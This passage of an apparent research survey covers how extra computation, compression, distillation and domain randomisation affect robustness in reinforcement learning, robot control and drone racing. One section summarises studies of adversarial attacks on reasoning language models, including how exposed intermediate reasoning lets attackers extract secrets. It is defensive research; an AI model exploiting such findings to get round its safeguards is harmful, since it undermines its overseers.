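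In the four-box game, the value of compute rose with $n$ and peaked in the first half of the episode. An early mistake can leave the agent in a position it can't recover from, while near the end most boxes are already in place and the right move is easy to find. An agent that used five passes in the first half and one in the second would make 40% fewer passes than one that used five throughout. Nobody has shown that it would work as well, since all the policies in the study used the same number of passes in every state. The measurements also come only from successful episodes.

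More computation could help an agent explore better and so collect better data, or it could help the agent learn more from the same data. To distinguish these effects, the researchers trained a second, passive agent on the experience of an active one. The largest improvement came when the passive agent used five passes and the active agent only one. So the active agent had collected the data needed for a good policy, even though it performed badly itself. Conversely, a one-pass agent that learned from a five-pass agent's data did worse than a one-pass agent that collected its own. This second result is harder to interpret, because agents often learn poorly from data they didn't collect.

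### Searching with a learned model

An agent with a model of the dynamics can use its computation for search instead. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) studies this in MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns a model, a policy and a value function together. Before each move, MuZero simulates possible futures, simulating more of the promising ones. The search results also serve as training targets for the policy.

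"On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning" tests MuZero on eight games and control tasks with different uses of search switched off. On a scale where an untrained policy scores 0% and full MuZero 100%, the median score was 46.7% with almost no search and 90.3% with search only during training. Search after training therefore added only about 10 points. By then the policy had learned most of what search could find, except in Go and in a task where it had to swing up a jointed pendulum.

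Search might be useful in unfamiliar situations, where the learned policy works less well. To test this, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a small Pac-Man game and tried them in others. Searching with the learned model gave very slight gains up to 125 simulated futures per move, but beyond that scores dropped sharply as the model's errors built up. A perfect simulator helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the new mazes. The search still relied on a value function and a policy learned from the old mazes to identify promising futures. The researchers point out that if those two generalise, it isn't clear that the agent needs a model.

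A year later, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, got more encouraging results from MuZero on Procgen. They trained on 500 levels of each game and tested on new ones, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible score:

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that learns a model but doesn't plan with it | 0.45 |
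| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also predicts its own future representations | 0.64 |

About two thirds of MuZero's advantage over plain Q-learning came from learning the model, even when the agent never used it to plan. Predicting what happens next apparently makes the network track things like enemies' positions. The extra prediction task in the last row helped for the same reason, though hardly at all with only 10 training levels. The benefits were smaller on new tasks for a simulated robot arm. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded 97.6% of the time on those and 26.5% on new ones, compared with 85.2% and 6.8% for Q-learning.

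Many newer planners depend on search much more heavily. They predict the future in a compressed representation of the camera image and score each candidate sequence of actions by how close it should bring the robot to a picture of the goal. A common procedure draws a few hundred sequences, keeps the best, draws more like them and repeats this up to 30 times before the robot moves. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, looked for a smaller amount of search that worked about as well for each planner and task. Some of their results:

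| Planner and task | Share of the full search | Success, full search | Success, reduced search |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTACT, moving a robot arm to a target | 3.3% | 85% | 100% |
| INTACT, moving a cube | 3.3% | 98% | 100% |
| LeWM, moving a cube | 13.3% | 71% | 74% |
| Fast-LeWM, pushing a T-shaped block | 26.7% | 95% | 89% |
| LeWM, moving a robot arm to a target | 80.0% | 82% | 82% |

INTACT and LeWM needed very different amounts of search for the same robot arm. A single round was enough for INTACT, probably because it starts from a learned guess at the right action. Its success rate fell from 100% to 85% with the full search, possibly because a long search finds action sequences that the model mistakenly scores highly, much as a planner can exploit errors in a learned reward.

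More planning can't always make up for a poor model. In a two-room navigation task in *Beyond a single latent space* (2026), LeWM succeeded 40% of the time with each of the four amounts of planning tested. A planner with two levels of representation succeeded 90% of the time with 92 milliseconds of planning per step. Without its upper level, it reached 68% in about the same time, and only 84% with 248 milliseconds.

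The same computation can also go into one careful plan or several quick ones. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that, with a small search, replanning during the episode raised success from 61.8% to 89.6% in a maze and from 12.5% to 36.1% in the block-pushing task. But when total search was equal, a single thorough plan solved 70 of 144 block-pushing episodes and repeated quick plans solved 52. A single plan is presumably less suitable when something may move after the robot starts.

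Li and colleagues use practice episodes to choose a fixed amount of search, which could be too small if the world changes. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) introduces DynaGoal, a set of tests that could show whether this happens, because the goal and layout can change and planning time counts towards a deadline. The language-model agents in *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) instead decide for themselves how far to look ahead. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, they did better than agents that ran a tree search with the same model.

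### Longer reasoning and resistance to attack

A language model computes more when it writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Liu and colleagues' agents kept more of their ability in unfamiliar environments when they reasoned before acting. However, most studies of reasoning length and robustness use adversarial attacks, inputs designed to make a model break its instructions.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more time to reason under a range of attacks. The models had not been trained specifically to resist these attacks. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, though for some kinds of attack it didn't. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*,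 found that smaller open models also benefit from longer reasoning.

The benefit depends on keeping the reasoning hidden. Wu and Xiang found that longer reasoning consistently made models less robust when an attacker could read the intermediate steps. This may be because each additional step is another chance to reveal a secret. If each step has a 1% chance of revealing one, 10 steps will do so about 10% of the time and 100 steps about 63% of the time, even if the final answer is always safe. Hiding the steps only partly solves the problem, because attackers can sometimes extract them, and a model that uses tools while it reasons may act on a bad step before it reaches its answer.

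*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. Models that are already robust therefore gain the most. In tests with altered images, less robust models benefited from reasoning only when the researchers weakened the attack, which moved the images closer to the training data. If this also holds for inputs that are unfamiliar but not attacked, longer reasoning will help least in the situations furthest from the training data.

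Longer reasoning can also make ordinary answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer. These tasks were chosen because they show this effect, and accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests, so the results show that the problem exists but not that it is common. Training may be able to fix this. Before reinforcement learning, the audio question-answering model in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) did much worse when it reasoned for longer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, longer reasoning brought no clear benefit. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 77.1%, at only 35 to 40 tokens.

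### What compression does to unfamiliar cases

People who need a policy that takes less computation to run often compress a good large one. Pruning removes parameters, and quantisation stores them with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantisation rounds each parameter to the nearest available value. The usual check for both methods is whether the average score stays the same.

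Early research on image classifiers suggested that this check can mislead. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that networks with very different numbers of parameters could have similar overall accuracy but behave very differently on a small subset of images. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, tested pruned networks on noisy images and on images from outside the training distribution. The number of parameters they could remove without harm varied significantly between tests, so a network that looks far too large on the standard test may need its extra parameters for other kinds of images.

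Recent studies have found something similar in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting objects in the right place, together with LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, background, object layout, starting position or wording, or adds sensor noise. Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Distill*, compared three such models before and after quantisation:

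| Model and quantisation method | Original tasks, before | Original tasks, after | Changed tasks, before | Changed tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA | 84.8% | 85.3% | 75.7% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, HoloQ-VLA | 84.8% | 84.4% | 75.7% | 73.9% |
| π0.5, QuantVLA | 97.4% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 90.4% |
| π0.5, HoloQ-VLA | 97.5% | 97.8% | 94.5% | 91.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, QVLA | 80.6% | 68.4% | 74.2% | 63.6% |

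In the first four rows, quantisation lowered performance by at most 2 points on the original tasks and by 2 to 9 points on the changed ones. In the last row, the policy lost more than 10 points on both, which the usual check would have detected.

The 9-point loss is probably too high as a general estimate, since the unquantised GR00T's score on the changed tasks had a standard deviation of about 7 points between runs. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) ran a much larger comparison of more than 180,000 episodes, in which each quantised policy attempted the same changed tasks as its original. Policies with no significant loss on LIBERO lost between 1.5 and 4.3 points on LIBERO-Plus. Most of these losses came from methods designed specifically for robot policies. Rounding each parameter to the nearest 4-bit value worked as well as the more elaborate general methods.

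Quantised policies reliably needed two to three times less memory, but they often weren't faster. On an H100, a data-centre chip, every quantised version of the two models that Bukhari and colleagues timed was slower than the original. In π0.5, this is because the methods compress the large part of the network that processes images and text, which runs only once per decision. That part takes 11 of the 130.5 milliseconds, so even if it took no time, the policy would be only 1.09 times as fast. The small part that produces the movements has 13% of the parameters, but it runs ten times per decision and takes 63% of the chip's working time. On the L4, a cheaper chip, some quantised versions were 4 to 14% faster. On the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer made for robots, the 4-bit versions were up to 1.9 times slower.

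Quantisation seems to harm the policy in only a few states, as it harms image classifiers on only a few images. Ruan and colleagues let the quantised GR00T control the robot but replaced some of its actions with the original model's. Replacing actions in the states where the two models disagreed most raised success on the changed tasks from 66.4% to 73.8%. Replacing them where the models nearly agreed made no difference.

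They then retrained the quantised policy to copy the original in 20% of the states it visited, chosen mainly because the two policies disagreed there, and success returned to 75.7%. Choosing the 20% at random gave 74.8%, so the selection method may matter little. They retrained and tested the policy in the same changed tasks, with different random seeds. The result therefore shows that some practice in new conditions can repair a compressed policy, but it doesn't show whether the repaired policy would cope with conditions it hasn't met.

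A pruned policy can match the original on familiar tasks too. *SPAR* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed almost half of π0.5's parameters, then used reinforcement learning to recover its performance. The pruned policy ran 1.78 times as fast on a robot's onboard computer and scored 97.8% on LIBERO, compared with 97.7% for the full model after the same reinforcement learning.

Although the two policies tie on familiar tasks, the pruned one may still do worse on unfamiliar ones, so the tie doesn't settle which to use. Suppose its success rate there is 6 percentage points lower (an invented figure). In the break-even formula, the full model then loses 0.001 successes per familiar case and gains 0.06 per unfamiliar one. If running the full model costs an extra 1% of the value of a success, it is worth using when at least about 18% of cases are unfamiliar. If the extra cost is 0.1%, the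 threshold is about 3%. The pruned model is probably good enough for a robot that works under fixed lights with a fixed camera, but the choice is less clear for one that people move from room to room.

Some computation can be removed with little loss of robustness. π0.5 normally divides each image into 256 pieces, called visual tokens. *When and What to Prune?* (2026) describes a method that keeps only 32 of them and does not change the parameters. Across 10,030 changed tasks, success fell from 85.7% to 84.5%, and the drop was at most 1.5 points for any one kind of change, even though the researchers had tuned the method only on standard LIBERO. Much of an image may be irrelevant to the task under any lighting, whereas parameters that seem useless in familiar conditions may be needed in unfamiliar ones.

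### Copying a policy to make it more general

Distillation trains a new network to reproduce the behaviour of an existing one. People often use it to obtain a smaller policy, but the copy can also generalise better than the original. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result about when this happens. They assume that the test situations are transformed versions of the training ones, for example rotations. If the original policy is optimal in training, the average of $N$ copies loses at most

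$$A\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

in new situations, where $A$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the problem and the networks. $\kappa$ measures how far the test transformations can be from the nearest one in training. Increasing the number of copies from 1 to 100 makes the second term ten times smaller but leaves the first as it was. Only more varied training data reduces $\kappa$, just as only new dynamics could reveal the hidden directions in Villin and colleagues' bound. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, so the researchers also tested the idea with ordinary ones.

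In the experiment, a simulated arm has to reach a target. During training, its shoulder is at one of a few evenly spaced angles around the target, and during testing it can be at any angle. All the policies below scored about 1.17 in training.

| Training angles | Copies | Score at new angles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.11 |

Doubling the number of training angles from four to eight helped more than using 100 networks instead of one. It also adds no computation per action, whereas averaging 100 networks requires running all of them.

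The second test used a grid of four rooms with changing layouts, which doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The original agent scored 0.92 on training layouts and 0.74 on new ones after 8 million steps. Weltevrede and colleagues recorded more of its behaviour on the training layouts, starting from places that a separate exploring agent had reached, and trained ten copies on the recordings. Together the copies did significantly better than the original on new layouts. Collecting the data took about 12% more steps, so this method needs fewer steps to produce several policies than training each by reinforcement learning, as LEEP does. Running all ten copies takes about ten times as much computation per action as running the original, if each copy is as large as the original.

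The training targets matter as much as the variety of the data. In one version, half of the recordings came from the exploring agent, which ignores rewards. A single network that cloned the recorded actions scored 0.15 on new layouts, and ten such networks scored 0.20, because they had also learned to copy the exploring agent's actions. Distillation avoids this by training the copies on the original policy's action probabilities in each state, including states that only the exploring agent reached.

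## Robustness experiments in simulated and physical control

The designers of a robot rarely know the exact friction of every floor or the mass of every load, so they often train its policy under a range of dynamics. They then have to decide what counts as doing well over the whole range. Let $J(\pi,\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $\theta$. Domain randomisation draws $\theta$ from a distribution $p$ and maximises the average return. Robust reinforcement learning maximises the return under the worst dynamics in a set $\Theta$:

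$$\pi_{\text{average}} = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[J(\pi,\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_{\text{robust}} = \arg\max_\pi \, \min_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\pi,\theta)$$

Suppose the parcel robot has to choose one speed without knowing which of three equally likely floors it is on. The returns are invented:

| Speed | Dry floor | Wet floor | Oily floor | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
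| Fast | 10 | 2 | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Medium | 8 | 6 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Slow | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Domain randomisation produces a policy that moves at medium speed, and robust training produces one that moves slowly. If the warehouse floor is always dry, the medium-speed policy earns 2 points less per trip than the best policy, and the slow policy earns 7 less. Robust training chooses the slow policy however rare oil is, because it maximises the worst-case score, which doesn't depend on how likely each floor is. A robot that could tell the floors apart would earn 10, 6 and 3 points on them.

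Some researchers soften the worst-case rule by measuring how far each speed falls short of the best speed for the same floor, then choosing the speed whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfalls are 15 for fast, 5 for medium and 7 for slow, so this rule selects medium.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied domain randomisation on a standard problem in control theory. The next state is a linear function of the present state and action plus noise, and the controller has to keep a quadratic cost low. An engineer runs $N$ experiments, estimates the dynamics from them and designs a controller. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over the dynamics that remain plausible, while robust control minimises the cost under the worst of them.

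For both domain randomisation and robust control, the proven upper limit on the extra cost from imperfect knowledge shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The limit for domain randomisation adds up the cost of misjudging each unknown parameter, while the limit for robust control multiplies the largest of these costs by the number of parameters. If misjudging one parameter costs 1 and misjudging each of nine others costs 0.1, the totals are 1.9 for domain randomisation and 10 for robust control. Upper limits don't prove that robust control does worse, but Fujinami and colleagues' simulations also suggest that it does, except when there are few experiments. Robust control did better then because it can keep a system stable while the estimates are still rough. It also takes more computation to design, even for linear systems.

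### Three algorithms and five training ranges

Hamed and colleagues also used their comparison of PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 to test how much the width of the training range matters. The 18 simulated tasks included walking, balancing a pole and spinning an object with a finger. They trained each algorithm on the normal dynamics alone and on four wider ranges. The table gives the ranges as multiples of the normal value. The near-normal test used the same ranges as "narrow" training.

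| Property | Narrow | Moderate | Broad | Extensive | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.85–1.15 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.8 | 0.7–0.85 or 1.15–1.3 |
| Damping | 0.7–1.5 | 0.6–1.7 | 0.5–2 | 0.3–3 | 0.5–0.7 or 1.5–2 |
| Motor strength | 0.85–1.15 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.6 | 0.7–0.85 or 1.15–1.3 |
| Friction | 0.7–1.3 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.3–2 | 0.5–0.7 or 1.3–1.5 |
| Limb length | 0.95–1.05 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

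PPO often led in wall-clock time because it ran 2,048 copies of each task at once, while SAC and TD-MPC2 ran one. The finger task showed the difference clearly: PPO was ahead by time, but SAC and TD-MPC2 needed fewer interactions. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the time curves highlight the best of six training runs, while the interaction curves show the average.

Randomisation helped all three algorithms on some tasks and harmed them on others. For example, it substantially improved SAC at walking and standing, but the wider ranges lowered scores for several combinations of algorithm and task. Hamed and colleagues found no sign that randomisation works less well with SAC or TD-MPC2 than with PPO, although engineers more often use it with PPO.

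Training on the broad and extensive ranges did not consistently beat training on the narrow and moderate ones, even on the shifted test, where all the dynamics fall within the two wider ranges. In the finger task, narrow training did well with all three algorithms, although every shifted test lay outside its range.

Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wide range makes the task harder to learn and gives the policy less practice with any one set of conditions. The ranges in the table imply that, if the five properties vary independently, only about one in 600 training worlds in the extensive range has all five near normal, and about one in 500 has all five within the shifted test's ranges. In the broad range, the figures are about one in 37 and one in 32. A policy can learn something from neighbouring values, but it can still have had little practice with a test situation that falls within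 its training range.

Chance may explain part of the uneven pattern. For each algorithm and training range, Hamed and colleagues tested only the best training run, on 15 sets of dynamics per test. They also ran the tests in the simulator used for training, so they did not measure how the policies handle differences between that simulator and a physical robot.

### Racing drones

Drone racing shows how much performance a policy loses by being general, because a cautious policy flies slower laps and a reckless one crashes. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained small networks to steer two racing drones, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers, through seven gates on a figure-of-eight track. For each drone they measured about two dozen physical constants, such as thrust and motor speed. They then trained specialist policies with each constant varied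 by 0, 10, 20 or 30% around its measured value, and a general policy on ranges that cover both drones.

These results are for the 5-inch drone. The crash rates come from 1,000 simulated runs, and the other figures come from three 12-second flights and their simulated repeats.

| Training | Crashes in simulation | Speed in simulation | Speed in real flight | Gates passed in real flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
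| Specialist, 0% | 2.0% | 11.3 m/s | 7.3 m/s | 9.7 |
| Specialist, 10% | 1.5% | 10.5 m/s | 8.7 m/s | 46.3 |
| Specialist, 20% | 0.3% | 10.0 m/s | 8.1 m/s | 48.3 |
| Specialist, 30% | 0.1% | 8.0 m/s | 7.0 m/s | 41.7 |
| General policy | 1.2% | 9.1 m/s | 7.8 m/s | 46.0 |

In simulation, more randomisation made the specialists slower and safer. In real flight, the specialist without randomisation failed after little more than a lap, because the real drone did not match its measured constants. Even a single drone on a single track therefore needed a little randomisation, but less than 30%.

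The general policy passed more gates than the 30% specialist, even though it can also fly a second drone. This is probably because the specialist's training varied the effect of each motor separately, which produces lopsided drones, while the general policy's training kept the four motors similar. Generality reduced performance more on the 3-inch drone, where the general policy passed 31 gates and the 10% specialist passed about 39. The specialists crashed in at least 99.8% of simulated runs on the drone they were not trained on.

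A policy can also generalise across tracks. *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported an early general policy that completed 97.4% of 1,000 random simulated tracks. In *Environment as Policy*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy to move the gates while the racing policy trained. This second policy received the highest reward for tracks of medium difficulty, measured by how many gates the racing policy passed. The resulting racing policy completed all six of their test tracks, in simulation and with a real drone. A policy trained on randomly moved gates completed two of the six.

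Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, argue that such methods lost a lot of speed in gaining even modest generality. Their method trains on 96 tracks in parallel. To make a track, a program scatters points in space, fits a smooth closed curve to them and places gates at equal distances along it, facing along the curve. It rejects tracks whose gates are too close to each other or to the edge of the space. Every track therefore has at least one smooth path through its gates, which random gate positions don't guarantee.

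The program replaces a track when the policy has stopped improving on it. For each track it computes the rank correlation $\rho$ between time and reward over the last 600 rounds of training, and switches with probability

$$p_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{1 + 1000\rho^2}$$

If the rewards show no trend, $\rho$ is 0 and the program always switches. The probability of switching is 9% at $\rho = 0.1$ and 0.4% at $\rho = 0.5$.

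Green and colleagues score a policy by averaging 1 divided by its fastest lap time over 40 new tracks, counting a track as 0 if the policy fails. Their policy scored 0.1652 and the 2024 method 0.0222, which is the 7.4-fold improvement they report. It completed 69.8% of runs, compared with 2.4% for the older method. (The older method's two figures don't fit together, since a 2.4% success rate with five-second laps would give a score of about 0.005. The success rates suggest an even larger improvement.)

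However, 31 of the 40 test tracks came from the same kind of generator as the training tracks, and the older method had not trained on such tracks. The new policy's advantage could be smaller on other kinds of tracks. Replacing the generator with random gate positions halved the score, but this result is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Switching tracks contributed less than weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's parameters small. Without weight decay, the policy scored 0.1004 with fixed tracks. Switching at random lowered this score by 3%, and switching when progress stopped raised it by 10%. Adding well-tuned weight decay then raised the score by about another 50%.

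The next table gives lap times in seconds from both studies. The specialists trained only on the track in question.

| Track | Specialist, 2024 | General policy, 2024 | Specialist, 2026 | General policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 8 | 4.26 | 4.75 | 2.55 | 2.94 |
| Kidney | 4.26 | 4.94 | 2.34 | 3.20 |
| Big S | 9.25 | 7.51 | 4.10 | 4.51 |
| Split S | not tested | crashed | 4.70 | 5.14 |

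The new general policy's lap times were 37.73% shorter than the old one's on the three tracks that both completed. But the specialists' lap times also fell by 40 to 56% between the two studies, so much of this gain probably came from better racing in general or from different simulation settings. The 2024 policy was 11% slower than the specialists of its time on Figure 8, 16% slower on Kidney and faster on Big S. Its main weakness was that it could fly few tracks.

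Green and colleagues describe their general policy as 14.52% slower than the specialists, dividing the difference in lap time by the general policy's own time. If the difference is divided by the specialist's time, as is more usual, the general policy's laps took 18% longer on average, from 9% on Split S to 37% on Kidney.

The researchers argue that these results count against a strict trade-off. The best evidence is that the general policy, when trained further on a single track, matched or beat a new specialist's lap times with about 23% of the training iterations. The specialists had therefore not reached the best possible performance on their own tracks. They seem to have memorised a path, since one crashed after the researchers added a gate exactly on the route it already flew.

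Whether a general policy must lose some speed depends on what it can observe. The track policy receives the positions of the next two gates, so it can fly a different line on each track, and only gates further ahead are hidden. Better training could in principle recover most of the lost speed. Ferede and colleagues' general policy has to fly two different drones without being told which is which, so it may have to compromise between them. They tried giving it the drone's true constants or a record of its recent states and actions, but were surprised to find that neither clearly helped.

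Training one general policy also takes less computation than training many specialists. In the 2026 study, the general policy and each specialist trained for 500 million steps, which took the general policy about two hours on one graphics card. A version that steers from camera images took 18 hours. With a real drone, the general policy completed every flight on the four tracks in the table, with laps about 7% longer than in simulation.

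### Policies that infer the dynamics

A policy that can work out the dynamics from recent experience doesn't need to settle for one compromise. SPARC, the method behind the racing policy for 100 unseen vehicles, trains two policies together. An expert policy receives the car's true properties $c$, such as mass and drive type, and a network $\psi$ compresses them into a short list of numbers. A second policy receives only a history $h$ of recent observations and actions, from which a network $\phi$ tries to reproduce the same numbers by minimising

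$$\left\|\psi(c) - \phi(h)\right\|^2$$

After training, the second policy runs without the expert. An older method, RMA (rapid motor adaptation), trains the expert first and then the second policy, so someone has to choose which version of the expert the second policy learns from.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* tests the method in the driving game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their properties are, trained on the most typical 80% and tested on the rest. The table compares SPARC with a policy that uses only the current observation. Lap times are relative to the game's built-in driver, and lower is better. A car that fails to finish a lap counts as 2.

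| Track | Policy | Lap time, familiar cars | Lap time, unseen cars | Unseen cars that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley | Present moment only | 0.993 | 1.064 | 95.2% |
| Grand Valley | SPARC | 1.000 | 1.049 | 98.1% |
| Nürburgring | Present moment only | 1.020 | 1.175 | 81.9% |
| Nürburgring | SPARC | 1.025 | 1.120 | 89.0% |
| Catalunya Rallycross | Present moment only | 0.932 | 0.956 | 100% |
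| Catalunya Rallycross | SPARC | 0.943 | 0.963 | 100% |

SPARC was 0.5 to 1.2% slower with familiar cars. On the two tracks where it did better with unseen cars, its whole advantage came from finishing more laps. Without the penalty for failures, its average on Grand Valley is about 1.03, and the simpler policy's is about 1.02. This comparison favours the simpler policy, which may have failed with the most difficult cars. On the short rallycross track, where both policies finished with every car, the simpler policy was faster throughout.

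A third policy received the car's true properties even during the test. It was the fastest with familiar cars on all three tracks. With unseen cars it was the slowest on Grand Valley and Catalunya, and it failed to finish on Catalunya with about 15% of them. On the Nürburgring it did slightly better with unseen cars than SPARC. Giving a policy the car's true properties is therefore not enough if it has never learned how to respond to such values.

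In a more controlled experiment, the researchers varied one car's power and mass by up to 25% in training and up to 50% in testing. SPARC finished in 99.9% of the unfamiliar settings and was faster on average than the policy given the true values. The history may have helped by revealing things that the list of properties leaves out.

An inferred context can be wrong when the dynamics are far from anything in training. Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *GRAM*, deal with this by making a four-legged robot fall back on cautious behaviour when it is unsure. As in SPARC, a network estimates a summary of the dynamics from the robot's recent experience. But it produces eight estimates, which tend to agree in familiar conditions and disagree in unfamiliar ones. If $\hat\mu$ is their average and $\hat\sigma^2$ their variance, the policy receives

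$$\hat z = \alpha\,\hat\mu, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left(-\beta\,\max(\hat\sigma^2 - \delta,\, 0)\right)$$

The policy adapts fully when the estimates agree and $\alpha$ is 1, but strong disagreement brings both $\alpha$ and the summary $\hat z$ close to 0. During training, whenever the summary is set to zero, an adversary learns to push the robot in the most harmful directions, so the policy learns to walk cautiously in that case. Queeney and colleagues set $\beta$ and $\delta$ so that $\alpha$ stays at 1 in about 90% of familiar moments and drops to 0.01 at the most uncertain 1%.

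The robot trained in simulation on flat, solid ground, carrying up to 3 kg of extra load. The moderately unfamiliar tests included a 6 kg load and a 5° slope, and the very unfamiliar ones a 9 kg load and a 10° slope. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the robot follows speed commands.

| Method | Familiar | Moderately unfamiliar | Very unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive training only | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
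| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Robust training only | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Compared with adaptive training, robust training scored 0.07 lower in familiar conditions and no higher under moderate changes, so it was worthwhile only for large ones. GRAM scored 0.02 lower in familiar conditions but higher under both moderate and large changes. By the break-even formula, ignoring any difference in computation, GRAM beats adaptive training once about 11% of situations are very unfamiliar, and robust training does so at 29%.

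Training one policy for both adaptive and robust behaviour was important. When Queeney and colleagues trained a separate policy for each and switched between them according to uncertainty, the combination scored 0.94, 0.74 and 0.41, almost the same as the adaptive policy alone.

Results also depended on which conditions the designers had anticipated. After they widened the training range to include loads of up to 9 kg, the adaptive policy did best with a 9 kg load, and the robustly trained policy was too cautious. Designers who know which loads to expect can therefore train for them directly. GRAM's fallback is for changes they did not anticipate, and it may still fail if those changes differ too much from the adversary's pushes.

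On a physical robot, each policy attempted a 6-metre walk five times in each of seven settings. The adaptive policy had scored highest in familiar simulated conditions, but it was the slowest on the ordinary floor, taking 8.6 seconds against 8.1 for robust training and 8.0 for GRAM. A real floor and real motors differ from the simulator's, so even an ordinary walk is slightly unfamiliar. In three of the settings (a 9 kg load, a slippery surface and a ramp onto foam), GRAM succeeded in all 15 trials, robust training in 12 and the adaptive policy in 2. The robust policy failed when its wide, cautious gait got it stuck.

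### Does robustness have to lower ordinary accuracy?

Researchers have argued about a similar trade-off in image classification, where it is easier to study mathematically. An adversary makes a tiny change to an image, often too small for people to notice, and the classifier gives the wrong label. Adversarial training defends against this by training on the worst small change $\delta$ to each image $x$ with label $y$:

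$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}\left(f(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in some problems no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong clue matches it with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of $d$ weak clues equals the label times a small number $\eta$, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

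With 10,000 weak clues and $\eta = 0.03$, each clue is nearly useless on its own, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary who shifts every weak clue by 0.06 can make them all point to the wrong label, which cuts the average's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

More generally, if a classifier's ordinary accuracy is $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is the error rate), its accuracy under attack is at most

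$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. An attacked example whose strong clue is correct looks just like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong clue is wrong. To be 99% accurate, a classifier must get most of those ordinary examples right, so it gets their attacked lookalikes wrong. More data can't help it tell the two apart.

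In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and correct answers that an attack can change because they lie too close to the boundary between classes. They built a training method that lets the user trade one kind of error against the other.

Other researchers questioned whether real images are like Tsipras and colleagues' example. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every image correctly, even after any change smaller than $r$. This classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class, and an image changed by less than $r$ is still nearer to its own class than to any other. The example doesn't meet this condition because its weak clues overlap between classes.

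But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust and accurate classifier can exist even when it can't be learned from the available data. Evidence conflicts on how much data helps. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) found that the loss of accuracy on a standard set of small photographs shrank as the training set grew, and might disappear with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when data was scarce and lowered it when data was plentiful. Both could be true if the loss first appears and then shrinks as data is added, though neither study tested this.

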